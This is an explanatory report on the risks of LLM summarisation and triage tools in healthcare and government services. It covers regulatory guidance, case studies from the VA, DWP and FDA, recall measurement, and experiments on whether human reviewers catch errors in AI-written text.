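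A very small error can have the same effect. Goodman and colleagues described an X-ray report that mentioned chills and a dry cough. The LLM's summary added "fever". Together, these symptoms typically suggest pneumonia, so the addition could lead a doctor to prescribe antibiotics. In a support rate, it would count as one unsupported claim among many.

Doctors' summaries also influence their readers. The commentary is an argument with examples, and it didn't measure how often any summary changes a diagnosis. An experiment could measure this fairly easily by giving doctors different accurate summaries of the same chart and comparing their diagnoses.

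### When a summarizer counts as a medical device

Goodman and colleagues also worried that many of these tools would fall outside medical device rules, which can require a manufacturer to show that a product is safe and works before selling it. Guidance that US and UK regulators issued in 2026 largely confirms this.

In the US, Congress excluded some software for health professionals from the definition of a device in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the Food and Drug Administration issued on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier, explains how the agency reads the exclusion. It isn't binding. Software stays outside the definition if it meets four criteria:

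- It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyzes medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives recommendations, without replacing the professional's judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

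The FDA lists "Patient data reports and summaries (e.g., discharge papers)" among the things that can satisfy the third criterion. Its examples are fairly mechanical, such as software that gathers possible care instructions to help a doctor assemble discharge papers. The guidance doesn't discuss LLMs or say whether a machine-written narrative of a hospital stay belongs in the same group, though a supplier could easily argue that it does.

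The fourth criterion is harder to apply to a summary. The doctor can always review a summary's basis by opening the chart, but she asked for the summary because she didn't have time to read the chart. The FDA says that software for time-critical tasks fails the criterion because a professional is unlikely to have enough time to check its basis. It also warns that automation bias can make people fail to act because nothing prompted them to. It doesn't extend the point about time to a doctor whose decisions aren't urgent but who has 20 patients and little time for each.

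The guidance also advises that the software's recommendations be based on inputs that "do not omit material information". This resembles the rule that Australian judges applied to the minister's briefing, but it covers only what goes into the software. An LLM given the complete chart can satisfy it and still omit a material fact from the summary.

*Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July by the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, addresses LLM summaries. It covers tools that record speech and turn it into text, including those that also draw on the patient's record. A product that drafts a discharge summary from the record for a clinician to review and edit is not a medical device, because its purpose is administrative. A product that also suggests diagnoses or treatments is a medical device, even if its interface carries a disclaimer. So is a product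 that saves its notes without review and orders tests by itself.

Whether a tool counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer intends, so tools that do the same thing can be classified differently. The MHRA gives the example of two tools that summarize a conversation. One manufacturer presents its tool as help with paperwork, so it isn't a device, while the other advertises that its tool "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", so it is. But a summary can guide a diagnosis however the tool is advertised, as the two accounts of the breathless woman would. The regulator expects manufacturers to design against known hazards such as hallucination, but its guidance leaves the safe use of non-device products to hospitals and to separate advice from the health service.

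There is a reasonable case for exempting plain summarizers from medical device regulation. Hospitals have long used dictation software and templates without device approval, and full regulation would slow down useful tools. But the exemption relies on clinicians to catch errors when they review the summaries. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* tells hospitals to look closely at what their chosen product can do and to check its certification where the rules require it. A hospital that buys a plain summarizer has no certificate to check, so it must test the product itself or rely on the supplier. In August, the law firm Mills & Reeve reported in *AVT* (2026) that HSSIB, which investigates safety in England's health service, had opened an investigation in this area.

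### The warning at Veterans Affairs

In October 2025, the VA's inspector general (VA OIG) began reviewing the health service's use of generative AI. It found a potential risk to patients and published an early warning on 15 January 2026, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Clinicians could already enter patients' information into two chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, to help with documentation, but the health service had no "formal mechanism to identify, track, or resolve risks" from them, as quoted by MeriTalk. Two officials were running the work through an informal collaboration.

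The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed on 11 June and made three recommendations. More than 15,000 staff were using the chat tools, according to The HIPAA Journal's *VA OIG Identifies Lack of Oversight of VA GenAI Chat Tools*. The news site FedScoop reported that the lack of governance had limited the VA's ability to monitor errors, and that the pilot of note-drafting software seemed to have more controls.

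A general chat tool is in some ways harder to oversee than a built-in summarizer. Each clinician writes her own instruction and decides which notes to paste in, so two doctors can get quite different summaries of the same patient. The summary will also leave out any fact that appears only in notes that weren't pasted. Testing the model once wouldn't cover all the ways people use it.

The two-page January memorandum described no case of harm to a patient, as the military news site Task & Purpose pointed out. The lack of examples is weak evidence of safety, because the VA's health service has no system for recording such cases, and a doctor who acts on an incomplete summary may never learn that it was incomplete. The VA could start collecting evidence cheaply by attaching a short feedback form to a sample of summaries, as Stanford did, and having a second clinician compare some of them with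 the full chart.

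## Sorting letters, patient messages and safety reports by urgency

When triage software puts an urgent letter in the routine pile, staff open it too late or not at all, whereas an official given an incomplete summary still has the rest of the page. Support rate and coverage don't measure this error, because sorting doesn't change the letter's text. The useful measures are recall, meaning the share of urgent items the software flags, and how long the urgent items it misses wait.

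### Post to the Department for Work and Pensions

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, gets about 25,000 letters a day that aren't on one of its forms. Staff call this post whitemail. A claimant writing about a new bank account may mention that she has stopped eating to pay the rent. If staff read letters in the order they arrive, hers waits behind all the earlier ones. In slides carried by UKAuthority, the department gave the risk of failing to help the most vulnerable claimants in time as a reason to automate.

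DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a transparency record from November 2025, describes how the department processes letters. Software turns each scanned page into text, including handwriting, and removes personal data. A model then checks the text for eight kinds of vulnerability, such as suicide and self-harm, domestic abuse and financial hardship. Letters that match go on a daily list with a document number and a theme but no name. An analytics team reviews the list before passing cases to staff who can help, and those staff can call up the original letter. A companion tool labels the remaining letters by subject, such as a change of address, so they reach the right team.

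The model is a version of BART, a relative of the 2019 model that Rickman used as a benchmark. DWP describes the tools as trained using an LLM, but this one is small and old by current standards, and here it only scores labels. It was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Developers turn each theme into a sentence, perhaps "This letter is about domestic abuse", and the model estimates how strongly the letter supports it. If the score passes a threshold, the letter goes on the list. The method doesn't require training on labeled letters, and in principle it can catch a letter that suggests abuse without using the word, such as one that says "he still has a key and came in last night".

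The published testing is limited. Developers used at least 15 invented letters per theme, some public examples and two real letters with the personal details removed, and they made sure the model handled the test set without failure. Passing a test set is weak evidence of accuracy if developers adjusted the system to pass it. Even in a fair test, a tool that misses 18% of the letters on a theme would correctly identify 15 in a row about one time in 20. Invented letters are also probably clearer than real ones.

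After launch, staff reviewed the model's output daily and adjusted the thresholds, which improved precision. The record gives no figure for recall. It states that redaction removes protected characteristics, which include disability and pregnancy. Thorough redaction could delete some of the details that show a person is vulnerable.

In January 2025 The Independent reported that DWP doesn't tell claimants about the system and that, according to its internal data protection assessment, people whose letters are scanned "do not need to know about their involvement". Welfare experts objected. A published record now describes the system online, but claimants would have to know to look for it. There is no appeal route. DWP says this is because the output doesn't affect anyone's award. People whose letters the model did not prioritise have no way to find out. Telling claimants about the system might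 lead a few to exaggerate, but it would also give people in danger a reason to say so plainly.

The strongest safeguard is that staff still handle every letter as they did before, so a letter the scanner misses should wait about as long as it would have without it.

The department has published better figures for a simpler tool. People on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, write to their case managers through an online journal. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes the software that flags possible risks of harm in about two million of these messages a month. The software, which isn't an LLM, searches for certain words and phrases, adds up their weights, and highlights the message in red if the total is high enough. Specialist staff used to add the flags by hand, which took over 24 hours.

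In 2024 the journal tool's precision was 15.3% and its recall 79.7%. About two in every 13 flagged messages were urgent, and about one urgent message in five got no flag. That precision is tolerable because opening a routine message takes a case manager little time. The recall may be overstated. The specialists whose flags trained the model looked only at messages containing particular keywords, so urgent messages without those words were labeled routine in the training data. If the 2024 figure rests on similar flags, it leaves out any urgent messages without those words that the tool missed.

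A mistaken flag has different consequences when it means a person is under suspicion. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department is also testing a model that picks claims to check for fraud and incorrect payments. Staff still make the decisions, but each wrongly chosen claimant goes through a review. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error.

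### Ten thousand messages

An invented example shows why recall is much harder to measure than precision. An office has a backlog of 10,000 messages, 200 of them urgent. The software flags 1,000, including 180 of the urgent ones.

| | Urgent | Routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,980 | 9,000 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Recall is 180 out of 200, or 90%, and precision is 180 out of 1,000, or 18%. But nobody in the office knows the recall, because nobody has counted the 20 urgent items that the sorting missed.

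If 20 of the 9,000 unflagged messages are urgent and a manager checks 200 of the 9,000 at random, each urgent message has about a 2.2% chance (200/9,000) of being in the sample. The chance that the sample includes none of them, and the manager finds nothing wrong, is about 0.978^20, or 64%.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the manager needs a sample of *n* messages such that

(1 − *n*/9,000)²⁰ = 0.05,

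which gives an *n* of about 1,250. That is more reading than the whole flagged pile.

The manager also can't tell from finding one urgent message how many there are. A sample of 1,250 would contain about three on average, and a count of three is compatible with roughly five to 60 in the whole pile, so recall could be anywhere from 75% to 97%. Finding none in a sample of 200 leaves even more uncertainty. If the software had missed 130 urgent messages, and so had a recall of only 58%, a sample of 200 would still contain none of them about one time in 20.

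Checking only the flagged pile is easier but much less informative. Staff open all 1,000 flagged messages anyway, so they learn the precision exactly without extra work. But this check doesn't show how many urgent messages the software missed. The flagged pile would look the same if the backlog had held 400 urgent messages and the software had missed 220 of them.

It can also lead the office to make the tool worse. The 820 false alarms annoy staff, so an engineer raises the threshold. The software now flags 500 messages, of which 150 are urgent. Precision has risen from 18% to 30%, but the software now misses 50 urgent messages instead of 20. The DWP's scanner may have avoided this, but higher precision after threshold changes doesn't show that it did.

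An office that eventually reads every message can measure recall with little extra work. Staff would mark each urgent message they find in the unflagged pile, and after a month the office would have a count of the urgent messages that weren't flagged. This is already possible for journal messages, because case managers can add flags by hand. The DWP could do the same with letters and publish the result.

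The example also shows why an office would want triage. If staff read 1,000 messages a day in arrival order, they reach about 20 urgent ones each day, and some urgent messages wait until day ten. With the software, they read 180 of the 200 urgent messages on the first day. The 20 it missed are spread over days two to ten, so staff reach them on day six on average, about half a day later than they would in arrival order. The days saved for the other 180 far outweigh that delay, but only if somebody reads the remaining 9,000 messages. If managers treat the flagged pile as the whole job, the 20 may never be read.

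### Patients' messages and emergency departments

Patients increasingly write to their doctors through online portals, and the clinics with the longest backlogs of messages often have the fewest staff to sort them. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* examines messages from patients on Medicaid, the US insurance program for people on low incomes. It notes that medical assistants or care coordinators usually read the messages first, and that practices serving poorer areas are short of these staff. Software that flags emergencies appeals to these practices because they can use it without hiring more people.

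Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) note in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* that doctors tend to deal with messages in the order the inbox presents them. They have an LLM choose the more urgent message in every possible pair, then sort the inbox by how often each message was chosen. An inbox of 30 messages needs 435 comparisons, which can run while the doctor is seeing patients. The model's choice may depend on which message it reads first, so one version of the method presents each pair in both orders and compares the probabilities.

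Comparing messages with one another partly avoids the need for an agreed definition of "urgent". Gatto and colleagues found no accepted scale outside emergency medicine, and clinicians in different specialties or places draw the line differently. They wrote a six-level scale with a hospital's clinicians and used another LLM to infer the level of most messages from the clinician's reply. A message counts as level one if the clinician told the patient to go to the emergency department, and level five if the clinician gave self-care tips. Small models trained this way sorted inboxes 15 to 16 points better than models of the same size without the training. Any mistake in a clinician's reply carries over into the label, though. A ranking also always puts some message first, so a doctor can't tell from it when nothing in the inbox is an emergency.

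Training on the task made a larger difference in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026). A small trained model scored 0.81 for urgency on macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the categories), while the LLM Qwen, given no examples, scored 0.295. The test messages were synthetic, which probably raised the trained model's score because it had learned from synthetic messages too.

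Emergency departments have far more data, because staff give each arriving patient an urgency level. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* ran seven LLMs on the records of 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The best two, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, gave the same level as the doctor for 61.7% of patients. Their agreement with the doctor was moderate, with a weighted kappa of about 0.47. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini pairs of notes on children, from 228,104 visits. It picked the sicker child 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and did better when the two children differed more.

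Models do best on short written cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six LLMs, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, chose the right level of care 89% of the time across 50 invented cases. Half of the cases were emergencies, so a rule that sent everyone to the hospital would have scored 50% and missed no emergencies. When the models were wrong, they mostly confused patients who could stay at home with patients who needed a routine appointment, which is safer than missing an emergency.

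Because real inboxes contain few emergencies, the share of messages sorted correctly is an almost meaningless measure. The software in the 10,000-message example sorts 9,160 messages correctly, or 91.6%, but software that flagged nothing would sort 98% correctly.

These figures don't show whether an LLM would do worse than the people who sort patients now. Even trained nurses misjudge a substantial minority of cases, according to *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*. The Greek study used the doctors' own urgency levels as the reference standard, so it couldn't measure the doctors' errors. Whether patients are rated too low or too high matters more than the number of errors. A patient rated too low may deteriorate in the waiting room, while one rated too high takes a bed from somebody else.

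### Typing errors and hesitant wording

Sorting by urgency should depend on what is wrong with the patient, not on how well she writes. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a method similar to Rickman's paired test. The study took just over 200 patient cases, some based on invented cancer patients and some from a medical forum on Reddit, and made nine altered copies of each. The copies kept the same medical facts but had changes such as typing errors, extra spaces, hesitant or dramatic wording, or a different gender for the patient. Four models answered three questions about every copy: whether the patient should manage at home, whether she should see a clinician, and whether she should get a resource such as a lab test.

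To allow for chance, Gourabathina and colleagues also reran the unaltered messages and subtracted the changes that this alone produced. The table shows the results for managing at home, in percentage points above that baseline, averaged over the four models.

| Alteration | Advice changed | Changed to less care | Wrongly changed to less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
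| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Hesitant wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Dramatic wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

(The last column covers only the cases for which there were doctors' answers to compare with, which is how it can exceed the one before it.)

Reports often overstate the study's findings. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* described a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage, but the study's figures of that size cover advice that changed in either direction. Typing errors made the advice less stable without clearly steering patients away from care. Hesitant wording shifted advice away from care by about three points, and dramatic wording by about six.

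Three points would still matter in a large system. A man who writes "sorry to bother you, it's probably nothing, but my chest feels a bit tight" has the same symptom as one who writes "chest tightness since this morning". The models' advice on whether to see a clinician also changed more for women than for men under most of the alterations, and the models more often wrongly advised women not to go.

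The study tested GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model, all now old. An LLM also wrote four of the nine alterations and read the models' answers, although the researchers checked its work by hand. They don't claim that any one alteration reliably shifts the advice in one direction. Their follow-up, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), also gave altered cases to clinicians and found that gender and writing style changed the LLMs' recommendations more than the clinicians'. Newer models may be less affected by these changes, but a clinic would have to check.

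This affects whose messages are among the 20 missed in the example. They could come disproportionately from people who write hesitantly or whose English is poor, and the office could not tell this from its overall recall. The DWP record lists non-standard spelling as a risk for its journal tool, which looks for particular words. A paired test would take little work because it needs no list of urgent messages. Testers add typing errors to 1,000 messages, run both versions, and count how many lose their flag.

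### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, an assistant built on an LLM. According to the agency, Elsa can summarize reports of adverse events, meaning harm that may be connected with a drug or device, to support assessments of a product's safety. The agency said it was already using Elsa to identify high-priority targets for factory inspections. The FDA's announcement gave no accuracy figures for either task.

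Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, reported that from the start some FDA employees found Elsa accurate and helpful while others got wrong answers. Later that month, officials told a conference that they had taken steps to ensure Elsa doesn't hallucinate the way other AI tools do, according to Regulatory Focus (2025).

In July, CNN published interviews with six current and former FDA employees. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025) reported that three said Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. One of them said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." According to Gizmodo, three had found it useful for work such as meeting notes and summaries.

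Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, replied that he hadn't heard those specific concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. The health department, which oversees the FDA, told Engadget that CNN had taken the agency's information out of context and relied on "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version. Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's head of AI, did acknowledge the problem and compared Elsa with other LLMs, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. His acknowledgment seems to conflict with what officials had said in June.

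A handful of interviews can't establish how often Elsa is wrong. They also concern invented or misrepresented studies, which staff can catch by looking them up. Staff would not have known to complain to CNN if a summary of 400 adverse event reports had left out the two describing liver failure, or if Elsa had put a badly run factory low on the inspection list.

With Elsa 4.0, the FDA began connecting the assistant to a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data sources, so staff no longer have to upload documents to each chat. The FDA says that human experts verify all inputs, analysis and outputs, but they can't easily check for documents that Elsa should have retrieved and didn't.

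AI also helps the agency decide which sites to inspect less closely. In May 2026 the agency announced a pilot of one-day inspections and said that AI tools, which it didn't name, help to identify low-risk sites. About 46 inspections were complete by then, and most had found nothing that required action, according to Mondaq's *FDA's One-Day Inspectional Assessments Pilot* (2026). The tools may be choosing low-risk sites well, or one day may be too short to find many problems. Inspectors can extend a visit if they see something serious, but this only helps with problems that show up on the first day.

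The FDA could tell these explanations apart by giving a random sample of the sites rated low-risk the traditional inspection of several days and comparing the findings with those from the one-day visits. The arithmetic of the 10,000 messages applies here too. Serious violations at such sites are presumably rare, so a few dozen clean inspections would prove little. The agency is developing measures for the pilot, including how often inspectors extend a visit, but it may be slow to act on them. Makary has resigned, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain.

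## Experiments on whether reviewers notice errors in AI-written text

Most safeguards for AI summaries depend on a person noticing when the text is wrong. In live use, nobody has a list of the errors reviewers missed, so nobody can say what share of errors they catch. Experimenters therefore put known errors into the text and check whether readers fix them.

### Doctors editing drafted replies

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care physicians each review an LLM's draft replies to 18 messages from fictitious patients, edit them as they saw fit, and "send" them. Four drafts contained serious errors, listed in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One had a typing error in a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination, one missed the signs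 of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* tested whether 20 physicians would notice four errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. At least 13 of them (65%) missed each error. The average physician missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one caught all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least 20% edited the draft but left the error in.

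These physicians had a much easier job than a caseworker with a 50-page transcript, because their source was a patient's message that they had in front of them. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggested that the 14 sound drafts had made the physicians less vigilant. If so, a more reliable tool could make reviewers less likely to catch each remaining error.

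The study was small, and doctors may take more care with real patients. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the results can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies. But some doctors who use AI in their daily work also doubt that they check it carefully enough. In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, most of the physicians interviewed described a "trust but verify" approach to AI-written notes, while others admitted they probably trusted the tool more than they should. One assumed it was accurate in languages the physician didn't speak.

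### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes, along with ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which the doctors were free to ignore. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

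In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% interval about 8 to 20). If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, where it would have been about 28 points. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

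Because the trial had no group without AI, it can't show how much of the 14-point gap came from doctors believing false advice. Some of the gap came from not having correct advice, since a doctor who noticed every planted error and ignored the advice would still tend to score below one who was given the right answer.

A study of mammograms separates them better, although its advice was a category, not text. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The suggestions were always right for the first ten mammograms, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

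| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists were looking at the image itself, so they had complete access to the source. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice, because no real product was used.

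### Evidence that people under-use AI

Some experiments find the opposite problem, that people reject correct advice from AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares how 1,592 members of the US public and a group of cadets at West Point, the US military academy, responded to advice from an AI decision-support system. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

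The 9% is 143 out of 1,592, which seems to include people who got correct advice and so could not have been misled. Among people who got wrong advice, the share who followed it could be a good deal higher. The experiment also covered only one kind of over-reliance, following wrong advice. It didn't test what people do when a system leaves something out, which is the usual failure of a summary.

*AI Consilium* (2026) cites reviews from 2026 in which clinicians using LLMs did better on average than unassisted clinicians on several measures of diagnosis, though the size of the benefit varied and the studies had a substantial risk of bias. This is compatible with Qazi's result. If a tool is right nine times in ten, doctors who always follow it may do better overall than doctors who never use it, but they will still be wrong every time the tool is.

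The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A percentage from any of these experiments may therefore not hold for asylum caseworkers.

### Noticing what isn't there

Readers can find some omissions without the source. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-written clinical notes without the source document and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. Some omissions leave an obvious gap, as when a note starts a new drug without giving a reason. The paper's own LLM checkers did about as well, catching 24.6% to 36.9% of planted omissions and wrongly flagging 2.7% to 6.2% of sound notes.

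Having the source helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. In a small study reported in *CARE* (2026), clinicians read both the source and an LLM's summary and highlighted important sentences that the summary had left out. Without software to help them, they found about half (50.4%). This figure is rough because the clinicians were three of the paper's co-authors and the texts came from a benchmark. It also can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of a quarter to a third, because the tasks differed. But these clinicians knew to look for omissions, and a busy caseworker usually isn't looking for them.

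### Choosing from a summary instead of the full text

Missing an error matters only if it changes what the reader does. Alessa and colleagues tested whether LLM summaries change people's buying decisions. They had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or LLM summaries of those reviews. Of those who read summaries, 84% said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the reviews. UC San Diego's article on the experiment describes summary readers as "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which makes them about 62% more likely.

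The researchers had picked summaries that changed the tone drastically, for instance from negative to positive. In the first version of their study, only 1.4% to 2.2% of review summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. If two summaries in 100 do this and each raises willingness to buy by 32 points, the average effect is less than one point. Smaller changes of tone are more common and presumably have some effect too, but the experiment wasn't designed to measure it.

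Sales data suggest that the effect also occurs outside surveys. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, a working paper on Amazon, finds that sellers who manipulate their reviews received more positive AI summaries than other sellers with similar ratings. After Amazon introduced the summaries, these sellers' sales ranks also improved more than their competitors' did. The comparison isn't an experiment, so these sellers may have gained for other reasons. *Soft Deception by Design* finds that AI summaries of hotel reviews inflate sentiment most for weaker hotels and for hotels with few reviews. This is a concern for public services, where the hardest cases may also have the least information on file.

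It is uncertain how much of this carries over to officials and clinicians. Somebody choosing a headlamp has little at stake, has no duty to look further, and is choosing by taste, which tone easily affects. But an official has to apply rules. In the invented housing case, the woman qualifies for a same-day place if she is in danger at home, however warmly or coldly the summary describes her. Training and accountability probably protect officials further.

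But many official decisions involve impressions, such as whether an applicant is credible or whether an older man is coping. The trials with doctors and radiologists also show that trained people follow misleading advice. Alessa suggested that the effect could be "much more extreme" when the stakes are higher, but that is a guess, and the effect could as easily be smaller. A department could test this by giving one group of caseworkers the full transcripts of closed cases and another group only the summaries, then comparing their decisions. Any difference would be the effect of the summaries, including their omissions, and no applicant would be at risk.

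### Remedies that experimenters have tried

*Links to source passages.* A link makes a false statement quicker to catch, but the reader may not follow it, or may not notice that the passage doesn't support the claim. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 dermatology questions with an LLM that cited source passages. The LLM's answer or citations were wrong on some questions, and the physicians hadn't been warned. The LLM made them more accurate overall, but it also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have.

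Designers are trying to make links more useful. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes an interface that splits a summary into claims, shows each one beside the evidence, and labels whether the evidence supports it. Like VeriFact, it can't show what the summary omits.

*Highlighting uncertainty* has some of the best evidence. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, ran a second trial with 72 doctors, six cases and ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a colored traffic light for each recommendation. Three LLMs from different families produced the scores. The doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to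 13.9).

The true benefit could therefore be very small or quite large. Since the doctors got both kinds of warning together, the trial can't show which one worked. Deliberately planted errors may also be easier for other LLMs to spot than an LLM's natural mistakes, which similar models might share.

Traffic-light labels can only mark sentences that are already in the summary, but software can also list possible omissions. With CARE's flags, the three clinicians' coverage of important missing sentences rose from 50.4% to 79.0%. That measure apparently counts a sentence as found if the software flagged it, whether or not the clinician agreed, so the rise partly reflects the software's own performance. All three clinicians also highlighted more omissions themselves. They removed or rewrote 56% of the unsupported sentences and left the other 44% in.

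*OmitEHR* (2026) tests software that flags likely omissions in LLM-written summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten flags for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician considered 141 of the 250 flags (56.4%) clinically meaningful, and both agreed on 71 (28.4%). For a comparable LLM pipeline, the corresponding counts were 83 and 17. For each summary, a doctor using the software would see five or six omissions that at least one of two colleagues might think worth adding, and four or five that neither would. The useful flags seem worth the effort of checking the others.

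Flags can also lead reviewers to miss errors that aren't flagged. In aviation and monitoring tasks, people have overlooked problems because an automated system failed to flag them. A reviewer who gets ten flags may fix those and stop reading.

*Reading the source first.* Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people deferred more to an AI's recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. The effect also appeared in physicians, and it was particularly strong when an LLM's explanation came first. The Scottish staff who reviewed Consult's labels also saw its ticks before reading each answer.

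However, in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* describes, doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Seeing the AI's opinion first can make doctors more deferential and still help them, as long as the AI is usually right.

A caseworker who reads a 50-page document before opening its summary saves no time, except perhaps when she needs to find something again later. A department could instead require her to read the document first in only one case out of 20, and to note her provisional decision before she sees the summary. This would keep her in practice, and she would notice when the summary left out something she had relied on.

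### Remedies that are still mostly recommendations

Adding a second reader should reduce the number of missed errors, but by how much depends on whether both readers miss the same ones. If each of two doctors misses two-thirds of the errors, as in Biro's study, and their misses are independent, both will miss 4/9 of them, or 44%. That share will be higher if some errors are hard for any reader to see. A second reader who knows that a colleague has approved the text may also read it less carefully.

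*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tests the idea with LLMs as reviewers, in 900 sessions with planted errors. Two reviews of the same kind together found 42.7% of the errors, while two reviews of different kinds, one by a different model, found 56.7%. The researchers chose this pairing afterwards and it was among the better ones, so the advantage may be smaller. It is also unclear whether human reviewers would show the same pattern. If they do, the second reader should work differently from the first, for example by reading the transcript and listing the important facts before looking at the summary.

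Planted errors could become a routine check as well as a research method. Airports already do something similar when software inserts images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners watch. In an office, a manager could alter a few summaries each month, see whether reviewers caught the changes, and restore the correct text before anyone acted on the errors. This would measure how well reviewers check, but none of the experiments described here tested whether it would also make them more careful.

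The most natural request is for more time, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that earlier studies had conflicting results on whether time pressure increases automation bias. In the first trial, Qazi's doctors had about 12 minutes per short written case, which seems generous, yet flawed advice still lowered their scores. Extra time won't help a reviewer who sees no reason to doubt the text. Reviewers do need enough time for long sources, though, since nobody can check a 50-page transcript in five minutes.

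### Green's argument against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examines 41 such policies and argues that they have two flaws. First, people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. They defer to bad advice, and when they do override an algorithm, they often override the wrong cases. Second, promising oversight that people mostly can't provide makes faulty tools look acceptable, so agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have to defend. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who signed.

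Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only after democratic approval.

Green wrote mainly about algorithms that score or recommend. His argument is in some ways stronger for summaries, because a risk score comes with the file, while a summary may be all that the official reads. When asked about inaccurate asylum summaries, the Home Office said that caseworkers must read all the evidence, but Green would presumably ask for proof that they do.

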